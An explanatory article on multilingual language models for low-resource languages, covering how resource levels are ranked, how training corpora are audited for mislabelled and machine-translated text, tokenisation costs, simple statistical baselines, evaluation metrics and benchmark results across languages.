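# Multilingual language models for low-resource languages: performance, bias and simpler alternatives

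## Low-resource languages and the models built for them

A low-resource language has little digital text, recorded speech or labelled data for training software, however many people speak it. Most languages are low-resource. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* counts 7,164 languages in use today, 23 of which account for more than half the world's population. Text on the web is even more concentrated. About 90 percent of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that language model developers rely on heavily, comes from twenty languages, according to Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) in *BYOL*.

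A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next. The best-known models need enormous amounts of text, which small languages lack, so the usual solution since the late 2010s has been to train one multilingual model on dozens or hundreds of languages at once. *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of Hugging Face, a public model library, which found that 215 of the 350 languages studied had no text-generating model of their own, and 47 had none at all, not even a multilingual one. Africa has roughly 2,000 languages, but *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twenty models and found support for only 41. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were supported consistently.

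### Why speaker numbers do not settle it

Languages with more speakers tend to have more data. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) finds that most language resources are in institutional languages, those used in government, schools and media, that also have many speakers. But there are large exceptions. Quechua, an Indigenous language of the Andes, has 7.3 million native speakers and Norwegian has 5.4 million. Yet Chang and colleagues point out that the training text of XGLM, a multilingual model Meta released in 2022, held 71 gigabytes of Norwegian and 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua, a ratio of more than 7,000 to one. Icelandic has few speakers and a strong web presence, while Saraiki (in Pakistan) and Kituba (in Central Africa) have millions of speakers and very little text online. *Lost in Translation* (2023) classes even Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian, with hundreds of millions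 of speakers each, as only medium-resource languages.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) reviewed 150 papers on languages described as low-resource and found no agreed definition of the term. The papers' criteria included money and politics, people and devices, data and tools, and how much say a community has over the technology. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, meaning examples that a person has marked with the right answer, at 39.8 percent. Lack of digitised text accounted for 1.7 percent.

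A language with more speakers and official status does not always have better digital support. About 2,000 of the Cherokee Nation's roughly 300,000 members speak Cherokee. Kalaallisut, or Greenlandic, has about 50,000 speakers and is Greenland's official language, but Ethnologue rates Cherokee's digital support higher. Some existing data also should not be used. One project recorded 24 hours of speech in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, but kept only 3.46 hours because community members considered it inappropriate to use the voices of speakers who had died.

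### Ranking languages by their resources

Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) produced the ranking that researchers cite most, in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in the catalogues of two distributors, LDC and ELRA, and by the number of Wikipedia pages, which they used to measure unlabelled text.

| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
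|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |

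Class 0 languages have almost no raw text or labelled data. Class 1 languages have some raw text but almost no labelled data, and class 3 languages have plenty of text online but too few labelled datasets. The table covers about 2,500 languages, roughly a third of those in use.

Joshi and colleagues' 2020 classes count each dataset as one unit, whether it holds a thousand sentences or a million. They chose this because a translation system needs millions of examples while a question-answering system needs perhaps a hundred thousand, but it makes the classes coarse. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) treats classes 0 to 3 as low-resource and adds that the 2020 classes may understate what is available now. It also lists three papers that call Basque low-resource, although Basque is in class 4.

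Newer rankings count text directly. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zamir and colleagues count words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection drawn from Common Crawl that covers more than 1,000 languages.

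| Ranking | Unit | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT Beyond English* | Share of Common Crawl | Over 1% | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.1% | Under 0.01% |
| Chen and Jumelet | Tokens in Common Crawl | Over 100 billion | 1–100 billion | 10 million–1 billion | 10 million or fewer |
| Zamir and colleagues | Words in FineWeb2 | Over 100 billion | 2–100 billion | 5 million–2 billion | 5 million or fewer |

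A language's resource level can vary widely depending on the ranking used. Joshi and colleagues place Breton in class 1, one step from the bottom, while Chen and Jumelet place it in their "mid" tier. Chen and Jumelet's lowest tier includes both Abkhaz, a living language, and Gothic, a dead one. Comparing "low-resource" results across studies therefore first requires checking which languages each study counts as low-resource.

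Common Crawl's published language statistics depend on an automatic detector that recognises 160 languages, so a page in any of the other 7,000 is either left uncounted or labelled as the wrong language. Some text is also not on the web. Chang and colleagues searched for collections in particular languages and, for 106 languages, gathered more text than FineWeb2 contains.

### How a multilingual model is trained

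The developer first builds a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens from a fixed list. The list comes from the training text, so it suits the languages that dominate that text. A sentence in a rare language breaks into more tokens, and because commercial models charge and compute by the token, its speakers pay more and wait longer. Some scripts also need more bytes. Chang and colleagues use an estimate that Khmer needs 3.91 times as many bytes as English to encode the same content.

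The next step is pretraining. The model starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across the whole collection. A large language model (LLM) trained this way can write text by choosing one token after another. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, for example, is an LLM that supports 201 languages and dialects.

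An encoder model learns a slightly different task, which is to fill in words hidden in a sentence using the context on both sides. It produces a vector for each token, a list of numbers that represents how the token is used in its context. Google's mBERT is the classic multilingual encoder. AfroXLMR is a later one, made by continuing the pretraining of an existing encoder on African languages. Encoders are much smaller than most LLMs. They usually have some hundreds of millions of parameters or fewer, while the largest model that Chen and Jumelet tested has about 35 billion. People use encoders to sort and tag text, not to write it.

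In both kinds of model, all languages share the same parameters, and each language influences them roughly in proportion to its amount of training text, so some have almost no influence. BLOOM, a multilingual LLM from 2022, was trained on 1.61 terabytes of text, of which only 0.07 megabytes, about the length of a long short story, was in Akan, a Ghanaian language with 8.1 million native speakers. The hope is that what the model learns from Spanish will also help with Quechua. Chang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, find that this transfer works best when the model is big enough and the languages are related or similar in structure. The alternative is a monolingual model, which doesn't share its parameters with other languages but has only one language's text to learn from.

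After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model. For an LLM, this mostly means further training on pairs of instructions and good answers, and then on people's preferences between answers. Chen and Jumelet call this whole stage post-training and note that it draws mainly on high-resource languages because so few instruction pairs exist in the others.

Fine-tuning can also turn a general model towards one language. Zamir and colleagues did so for Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, and for Māori. They began with a multilingual model that already had some grasp of the language. They resumed pretraining on a mixture of real Chichewa text, English text that a translation system had put into Chichewa, and ordinary English, which keeps the model from losing its English. An LLM cleaned and rewrote this material first. Next they fine-tuned on instructions, many of them machine-translated as well.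 Last, they merged the resulting specialist with the original model by adding up parameters:

M = G₀ + α(G₁ − G₀) + β(E − G₀)

G₀ is the original pretrained model, G₁ its instruction-tuned version and E the Chichewa specialist. Each bracket holds the changes from one course of training, and α and β set how much of each to keep. These changes can be added together because all three models share a starting point, so their parameters still correspond. The main weakness is the translated text, because the model learns any recurring quirks of the translation system as Chichewa.

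Zamir and colleagues consider even this infeasible for languages with fewer than about five million words of text. They instead translate the user's question into English, let an LLM answer in English, and translate the answer back. A mistake in the first translation carries through to the later steps.

### Prompting and cross-lingual transfer

Most people who use an LLM never fine-tune it. They prompt it by describing the task in words. *ChatGPT Beyond English* evaluates ChatGPT with a task description and no worked examples, and compares descriptions in English with descriptions in the language of the test. Researchers can also compare the probabilities a model gives to different sentences. Chen and Jumelet take two sentences that differ in one inflection, only one of them grammatical, and check which gets the higher probability. They also ask the model which sentence is correct and record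 its answer, 1 or 2. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, because the second also requires it to follow an instruction.

Encoders can't be prompted to do a task, so they need another method. The standard one is zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, which Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) used in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* to classify product reviews from very negative to very positive. They added a small classification layer with random parameters to mBERT, whose pretraining text includes both English and Japanese. They trained the layer and the encoder together on about two million English reviews labelled by star rating, then applied the classifier to Japanese without using any labelled Japanese examples. For comparison, they also built classifiers by monolingual transfer, each using a single-language encoder and 200,000 labelled reviews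 in that language.

The method assumes that what the model learned about praise and complaint in English transfers to Japanese words with the same meaning. It often does, but translations don't always carry the same feeling. For example, the Japanese *gaijin* means roughly "foreigner" but is more negative than the English word. "Zero-shot" here means no labelled examples in the target language, while in the ChatGPT evaluation it means no examples in the prompt.

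### Models for speech

Many low-resource languages are mainly spoken, and two kinds of model handle audio. Transcription-only models, such as OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS, turn recordings into text, and some also translate. Developers train them on recordings paired with transcripts, often after pretraining on recordings alone, which helps with languages that have few transcripts.

A speech-language model joins an audio encoder to an LLM, so a person can play it a recording and ask for a transcript, a summary or an answer to a question in the recording. Google's Gemini models accept audio in this way. What the LLM learned from text can help it guess an unclear word, but it can also mislead it. A model trained on little text in a language may write a fluent sentence in a related language with more training text. A wrong answer to a spoken question does not by itself show whether the model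 misheard the words or misunderstood them.

### Simple statistical models

None of this machinery is necessary for a basic prediction of the next word. An n-gram model does it by counting. The simplest useful version, the bigram model, looks only at the word before, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook, give the formula:

P(w | v) = count(v, w) / count(v)

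In words: the probability of w after v is the number of times w followed v in the training text, divided by the number of times v occurred. Suppose the whole training text is ten words long:

*the rain fed the river and the river fed fields*

"The" occurs three times, and "river" follows it twice, so P(river | the) = 2/3. "Rain" follows it once, so P(rain | the) = 1/3. "Fed" occurs twice, once before "the" and once before "fields", so each has a probability of 1/2.

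"The fields" is good English, but if the pair never occurs in the training text, its count is zero, which makes the probability of any longer text containing it zero too. The bigram models that Chang and colleagues trained handle this with back-off, which multiplies the second word's overall frequency by a penalty of 0.40 when a pair is missing. "Fields" is one word in ten, so P(fields | the) becomes 0.40 × 1/10 = 0.04.

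This rule is rough because the probabilities it gives can add up to more than 1. After "the", the probabilities of "river" and "rain" already sum to 1, and the four other words add 0.40 × 7/10 = 0.28, for a total of 1.28. Without rescaling, the rule makes a bigram model look slightly better than it is, which matters when the model narrowly beats a neural one.

Longer n-grams capture more context but need more data. Jurafsky and Martin count 29,066 distinct words in Shakespeare, which can form about 844 million pairs, but his works total fewer than 900,000 words. Almost every three-word sequence in new text will be missing from a small training corpus. Chang and colleagues stopped at bigrams because longer models would have backed off to shorter n-grams so often that the results would have depended on the backoff penalty.

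Counting also works for classification. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the share of training documents in a category by the probability of each word in the new document within that category, and picks the category with the highest product. It ignores word order, and is called naive because it treats the words as independent of one another. In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use three negative film reviews and two positive ones to classify the phrase "predictable with no fun". They add one to every word count, so that a word unseen in one category doesn't make the product zero, and they drop "with", which appears in none of the five reviews. The negative category scores 3/5 × 2/34 × 2/34 × 1/34, about 0.000061, and the positive one scores 2/5 × 1/29 × 1/29 × 2/29, about 0.000033, so the classifier labels the phrase negative.

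Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The sum starts at +0.41 in favour of "negative", because negative reviews are more common in the training set. "Predictable" adds 0.53, "no" adds another 0.53, and "fun" subtracts 0.85. The total, +0.62, is above zero, so the prediction is "negative". A model that adds up feature weights and compares the total with a threshold is called a linear classifier. Naive Bayes gets its weights from counts. Logistic regression, the other common choice, adjusts its weights to separate the labelled examples as well as possible, and is often more accurate. Practitioners usually scale the counts first so that a word found in every document matters less than a rare one, a scheme called TF-IDF.

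Short runs of characters can also serve as features, and they often suit low-resource languages better than words do. Inuktitut words are so long that many occur only once even in a large corpus, and in languages without a standard spelling, the same word appears in several forms. Two spellings of a word still share most of their three- and four-letter runs. According to Jurafsky and Martin, character counts of this kind are the most effective naive Bayes features for identifying a text's language. One widely used tool, langid.py, uses 7,000 of them.

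A linear classifier trains in seconds on a laptop, and anyone can read its weights. It cannot write text, and if its features are single words, it misses the negation in "not good" unless someone adds a feature for it. It has no pretraining, so it needs labelled examples in the language itself, which cross-lingual transfer is designed to avoid.

### Scoring the models

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. It is the inverse of the probability the model assigns to the text, with the Nth root taken for N words so that long and short texts are comparable. For example, given the first word of "the river fed the fields", the ten-word model above predicts the other four with probabilities 2/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 0.04, whose product is 1/150. The perplexity is the fourth root of 150, or 3.5, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as an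 even choice among 3.5 words. Without the unseen pair at the end, the perplexity would be 1.8.

On newspaper English, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model based on single-word frequencies, 170 for one based on two-word sequences and 109 for one based on three-word sequences. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and multilingual models split text into different units. Chang and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities that models assign to the second half of each sentence, given the first half, which provides evidence of the language. Lower perplexity usually goes with better results on practical tasks, but it doesn't guarantee them on any particular task.

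Accuracy, the share of right answers, means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. Guessing gets 50 percent on MultiBLiMP, the set of sentence pairs that Chen and Jumelet use, and 25 percent on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question. An accuracy of 30 percent is therefore slightly better than guessing on Belebele but much worse than guessing on MultiBLiMP.

Accuracy also misleads when one category is rare. If 100 tweets in a million are about a certain pie company, a program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99 percent accurate but useless. F1 avoids this problem by combining precision (P), the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, with recall (R), the share of real cases that the program caught, in the formula F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If a filter flags 19 emails as urgent, 8 of them correctly, and misses 8 other urgent emails, its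 precision is 8/19, or 0.42, its recall is 8/16, or 0.50, and its F1 is 0.46. With several categories, the macro average gives each category equal weight, while the micro average pools all decisions and so mostly reflects the most common category. Hateful posts are rare, so the macro average is the better measure for them.

The chrF score compares a machine translation with a human one by the short runs of characters they share, usually one to six characters long. It combines precision and recall much as F1 does. The older BLEU score matches whole words, so a word with the wrong ending gets no credit. chrF gives partial credit, which is fairer to languages with many endings. Neither score measures meaning, so a translation that drops a "not" can still do well on both.

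Word error rate (WER) measures errors in speech recognition. It is the number of substituted, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If the speaker says "the river fed the dry fields" and the transcript reads "the river fed dry field", one word is missing and one is wrong, so WER is 2/6, or 33 percent. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 percent. Character error rate is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. In this example, five of the 28 characters, counting spaces, are missing, so the rate is 18 percent. The two rates can differ widely in a language like Inuktitut, where one word can express a whole English phrase and a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error.

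## Audits of the training text

Researchers audit training text by counting how much of it belongs to each language and by reading samples of it. The counts show that older models had very little text in some languages. Akan makes up one byte in every 23 million of BLOOM's training text, and the version of XGLM built for wide coverage, with 134 languages, was trained on very little Quechua.

Newer collections are larger and list many more languages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2* from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the latest from April 2024. It holds 20 terabytes of text, about five billion documents, in 1,868 combinations of language and script. But 642 of those combinations have 100 documents or fewer, and only 203 have at least 10,000. English is in a separate collection. According to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026),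 13.3 percent of FineWeb2's documents are Russian, 7 percent are French, and less than 0.5 percent are in African languages. Africa has more than a quarter of the world's languages.

Even these figures are only as good as the labels on the documents, and for small languages the labels are often wrong.

### Reading a hundred lines

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) made the poor quality of many multilingual datasets widely known. Fifty-one volunteers read samples from 205 single-language corpora in five public datasets, usually 100 lines from each. They marked each line as usable, in the wrong language, not language at all, or, in translation datasets, a wrong translation. In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was.

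| Dataset | Usable, each language counted equally | Usable, weighted by size | Corpora less than half usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translations) | 29% | 54% | 44 of 65 |
| WikiMatrix (translations) | 24% | 51% | 19 of 20 |
| ParaCrawl (translations) | 76% | 83% | 4 of 21 |
| mC4 (web text) | 72% | 93% | 9 of 48 |
| OSCAR (web text) | 87% | 99% | 11 of 51 |

The gap between the two percentage columns helps explain why few people had noticed the problem. The eight largest languages in mC4 make up 63 percent of its lines, and all eight are nearly clean. Developers had also tested their datasets mainly on larger languages.

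A sample of 100 lines gives only a rough estimate. If half of a corpus is usable, the sample will typically put the figure between 40 and 60 percent, which is precise enough to tell a good corpus from a very bad one. Many of the volunteers did not speak the language they were checking. Non-speakers chose the same label as speakers 98 percent of the time on OSCAR, but on CCAligned they agreed only 79 percent of the time even on whether a line was usable. The volunteers were told to be lenient, so the true quality is probably lower than their ratings suggest. But Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately picked many of the smallest corpora, so 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for all languages.

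They also warned of "representation washing", in which a dataset's long list of languages gives an impression of progress that its contents don't support. Five years later, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, found a clear case in Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker labelled 100 examples from each of the available corpora. Multiplying each corpus's size by the usable share of its sample gives a rough idea of how much is really there:

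| Corpus | Listed size (examples) | Usable in sample | Implied usable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (Lombard–English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | 87,000 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 193,000 |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 154,000 |
| OLDI Seed (Lombard–English) | 6,193 | 99% | 6,100 |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 300 |

NLLB is nominally 25 times the size of Glot500 but probably contains less Lombard. The 1 percent figure is based on a single usable example, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. HPLT 3.0, released in 2025, has the same problem as the 2021 datasets. Much of its text labelled Lombard is in the neighbouring languages Romansh, Ladin or Piedmontese.

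### How pages get the wrong label

Most web crawls label the language of each page with a small, fast classifier that looks at runs of characters. These classifiers, including Common Crawl's own, may assign a page in a language they weren't trained to recognize to the nearest match. Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, an unrelated language from Ghana.

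Even a classifier that is almost always right can also fill a rare language's corpus with text in other languages, because so few pages are in the rare language. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, 10,000 of them in one small language, and the classifier recognises 90 percent of those. Suppose it also gives that label to 0.006 percent of the other pages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports this as the average false positive rate across 1,351 languages for GlotLID, the classifier behind FineWeb2. In that case, the corpus will contain 9,000 correct pages and 60,000 wrong ones, so 87 percent of it will be in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report that wrong-language text sometimes makes up more than 90 percent of the corpus for a small language with a large close relative.

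Real web pages are also harder to classify than the usual test sentences. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had more than eighty volunteers mark the language of web text, producing 373,230 labelled lines in 109 language varieties. GlotLID's average F1 on the languages it covers was 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences, 93.0 on Bible text and 68.6 on the web lines. The three tests cover different languages, so web text may not account for the whole drop. The best score on the web lines was 79.3, from a classifier that covers only 68 of the 109 varieties. OpenAI's GPT-5, an LLM, did worse than GlotLID on a set of African languages, scoring 66.6 against 90.6.

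Actual performance may be worse than these scores suggest, because the test left out any text that existing classifiers miss entirely. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used those classifiers to find candidate pages, since asking volunteers to search random web pages for a rare language would have taken far too long.

Stricter filtering removes more text in the wrong language, but it can also discard good text. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger classifier over CCAligned's Lingala, the share in the right language rose from 8 to 80 percent. The classifier also removed half of the good sentences and left about 3,000, probably too few to build anything with. Penedo and colleagues adjust the cut-off for each language, and the best setting for Swahili discarded almost 65 percent of the pages labelled as Swahili. About a third of FineWeb2's languages still had serious contamination after the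 main filters, so Penedo's team added a check for words that are common in the language and rare elsewhere. This improved precision by almost 30 percent for some of the three languages they checked by hand.

### Bibles, stubs and machine translation

Text in the right language can still be a poor sample of it. In 70 percent of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, more than half of the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues give two reasons. Some languages have little else online, and the Bible is often the only clean text available for training a language classifier, so the classifier learns to recognize scripture and misses other kinds of text, such as forum posts. The size of each effect is unknown, but better classifiers could fix only the second.

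Wikipedia's smaller editions don't always deserve its reputation for quality. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, took every edition except English and removed characters in the wrong script, identical articles and near-identical ones. This deleted 29.36 percent of the articles but only 11.68 percent of the characters, because most of the duplicates were short. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60 percent of its articles, many of which contained only the word *Ìtokasí*, "reference". In the edition in Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 pages about different places had the same one-sentence text. The edition in Cebuano, a Philippine language, lost 80 percent of its 6.1 million articles, most of them written by bots.

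Wikipedia's article counts affect other measures, such as Joshi and colleagues' classes, which place Cebuano in their upper half. But small editions can still be good. Of the languages in Joshi and colleagues' two lowest classes, 113 have editions in the best of Tatariya and colleagues' four quality tiers, which suggests that committed editors maintain them. Removing the duplicates also seems to do little harm, since models trained on the cleaned text mostly matched or beat those trained on all of it.

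Duplicate removal cannot catch a fluent but bad machine translation, because each one is different. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's own audit of the Inuktitut edition found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences. These figures are estimates by people who know the editions well, not systematic counts. The "doom spiral" is the worry that new translation systems will learn from these articles and repeat their mistakes. Bad translations also affect larger languages. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors restricted several paid contributors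 after finding AI translations with swapped sources and invented sentences.

For the web as a whole, the evidence is less direct. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) reports that, of 6.38 billion sentences with a translation online, 57.1 percent exist in three or more languages. People rarely pay to have an ordinary sentence translated into eight languages, so a high number of translations is a sign of machine translation. Sentences in the ten lowest-resource languages appeared in 8.6 languages on average, against 4.0 for the ten highest. The widely translated sentences were also shorter and more predictable. Some of the gap between 8.6 and 4.0 could come from the Bible, which human translators have put into more than a thousand languages and which makes up much of the online text in small languages.

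Machine-written pages get through modern filters even in better-resourced languages. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, used an LLM with search tools to look for systematic defects in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb2. The largest was a network of machine-generated sites whose 1.4 million pages made up 5.3 percent of the documents and 12.3 percent of the words. At its peak, the network accounted for 38.7 percent of the Slovak text from one 2023 crawl. A native speaker labelled samples without knowing where they came from and confirmed six of the LLM's seven findings. The seventh, a supposed set of machine-translated sites, was no worse than ordinary pages.

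Each run cost under three dollars, but showing the same LLM a batch of documents that the classifier was unsure about worked better than letting it explore, and cost less than half as much. The method may also work less well for languages that nobody has audited. The LLM reads Slovak well, but a model that barely knows Dagbani may not notice that a Dagbani page is nonsense, so someone who speaks the language would still have to check its findings.

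### Bytes, tokens and the price of a prompt

Corpus sizes in megabytes also mislead because some languages need more bytes than others for the same content. Chang and colleagues define a language's byte premium as the number of bytes it needs for each byte of English with the same content. Khmer's is 3.91, partly because each Khmer character takes three bytes in the standard encoding, while an unaccented Latin letter takes one. A gigabyte of Khmer therefore holds about as much content as 256 megabytes of English. Chang and colleagues divide each corpus's size by the premium before comparing languages.

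The premium also affects anyone who types a prompt in Khmer, though by how much depends on the tokeniser. Take an English prompt of 6,000 bytes, about 1,000 words. English text averages about five bytes per token, so that is 1,200 tokens. The same content in Khmer takes 23,460 bytes, and the number of tokens depends on how much Khmer text each token covers:

| What one token covers | Tokens for the Khmer prompt | Compared with English |
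|---|---|---|
| One byte | 23,460 | 19.6 times |
| One character (three bytes) | 7,820 | 6.5 times |
| Five bytes, as in English | 4,692 | 3.9 times |
| About six and a half characters | 1,200 | The same |

The first row shows a tokeniser that has learned no Khmer and falls back on single bytes. The last row requires a tokeniser trained on a lot of Khmer. If a provider charged $5 per million tokens, a million prompts of this size would cost $6,000 in English and $23,460 in Khmer at five bytes per token. Models also limit how many tokens they accept at once, so at that rate a Khmer speaker could fit only about a quarter as much of a document into one request as an English speaker could.

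Working out how many tokens a Khmer prompt uses therefore requires running it through the particular model's tokeniser, because the byte premium alone isn't enough. Developers can reduce the problem by comparing tokenisers before choosing one, as Penedo and colleagues did when they measured how many tokens per word existing ones needed across nine languages. Chang and colleagues avoided it by training a separate tokeniser for each language, which a single multilingual model can't do. Hussen and colleagues still list tokenisation bias among the main obstacles for African languages. Azime and colleagues suspect it explains why results for Amharic, which has its own script, were good for sorting text by topic and much worse for translation, but they didn't test the idea.

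### Data volume and scores

Azime and colleagues also checked whether languages with more text get better results. For 14 African languages, they compared the amount of text in FineWeb2 with the scores of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a share of its English scores. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and scored highest, and Wolof was among the lowest-scoring languages.

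The uncertainty is large because there are only 14 languages, so Azime and colleagues urge caution. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent range runs from about 0.55 to 0.95 for topic classification and from about 0.15 to 0.9 for translation, so the link for translation could be anywhere from weak to very strong. FineWeb2 is also only a stand-in for GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. Some of the scores may be unreliable too. Azime and colleagues blame Yoruba's low translation score partly on known faults in the test set.

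The amount of usable text may matter more than the total. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the scores of a translation system trained on similar data. For translation into English, the scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the usable share of the text, 0.66 with corpus size and 0.73 with their product, which is roughly the number of good sentences. The product also had the highest correlation for translation from English, at 0.80. These differences are small for a sample of 21 languages, but they are in the expected direction.

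None of this proves that more text causes better scores, because languages with more text also tend to have official status, more schooling and better test sets. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) trace the shortage of data back to language policy, noting for example that Nigeria gives regional recognition to three of its 512 Indigenous languages. They conclude that policy directly affects model performance. That is plausible, but a comparison across languages can't separate policy from the number of speakers or a country's wealth. Separating these causes requires experiments that change only the training data.

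### Scarce text and bias

An audit examines the training text without running the model, so it cannot measure what the model learned from a bad page or whether later training corrected it. A model may also do better in a language than that language's share of the text would suggest, because of transfer from related languages.

The same limit applies to bias, meaning a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in a system's outputs or errors for different social groups. In Lombard, for example, unrepresentative text could lead to bias. The valid text in most of the corpora is overwhelmingly in Western spellings, and Signoroni and Rychlý found almost no real text in Eastern varieties such as the one spoken in Brescia. The standard translation test has no misaligned sentences, but even there only about 15 percent of the text is Eastern. A model trained on these corpora might well serve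 people in Milan better than people in Brescia, and the test might not reveal it.

Problems in the training text may not appear in a model's output. A model might handle Western and Eastern Lombard equally well even if its training text favors one, because the two are largely mutually intelligible. The direct check would be to give the model the same questions in both spellings and compare its mistakes. A model could also learn a stereotype from English and repeat it in a language whose own text is balanced. In 11 of the CCAligned corpora, more than a tenth of the sampled lines were pornographic, which is a good reason to check how models describe women in those languages but does not show what they would write.

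## Benchmarks of text models

Audits show where a model is likely to be weak, and benchmarks test this by giving the model questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. On some benchmarks, the best models now do almost as well in Yoruba as in English, but on others no model does much better than guessing in languages spoken a few hundred kilometres from where Yoruba is spoken. Most of this difference comes from the form of the test, the choice of languages and the size of the model.

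### Translated exams

The most common kind of benchmark is an English exam translated into other languages. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives the results of the company's November 2026 models in English and 14 other languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score.

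| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable is the largest and most expensive of the four models and Haiku the smallest. The gap between Spanish and Yoruba is 1.3 points for Fable and 11.1 for Haiku.

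Reporting a model's score as a percentage of its English score can make the gap between languages look smaller than it is. Anthropic doesn't give the English scores on this page, but if each model scored 90 percent in English, Haiku would score 78.3 percent in Yoruba. Its share of wrong answers would more than double, from 10 to 21.7 percent, while Fable's would rise only to about 11 percent.

Fable's gaps are small enough that missing answers could affect them. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer, up to 1.7 percent for any one score. If more hard questions went unanswered in Yoruba than in English, the table would slightly overstate Fable's Yoruba performance. All four models ran at their highest reasoning setting, which is slower and costs more than ordinary use.

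English is not always a model's best language, which makes it a questionable baseline for comparison. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on short scenarios with yes-or-no questions in 12 languages. One scenario states that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. The 40 native speakers tested in each language scored between 94 and 98 percent. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 94 percent in Spanish, 92 in Catalan, 82 in English and 59 in Japanese, where guessing would score 50. Its Catalan score was therefore 112 percent of its English score. Catalan has far less text online than English or Japanese, but it is close to Spanish, and all three models tended to be more accurate in languages closer to Spanish.

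Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that professional translators translated the MMLU exam into 13 languages for OpenAI, including Swahili and Yoruba. In those two languages, the reasoning version of GPT-5, from 2025, did marginally better than o3, which OpenAI lists as its predecessor. The version that answers without long reasoning did marginally worse than o3 in every language. There is less evidence for OpenAI's newer models. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a September 2026 model, is available in Swahili, but its result tables cover coding, science, cybersecurity and other skills and include no multilingual test.

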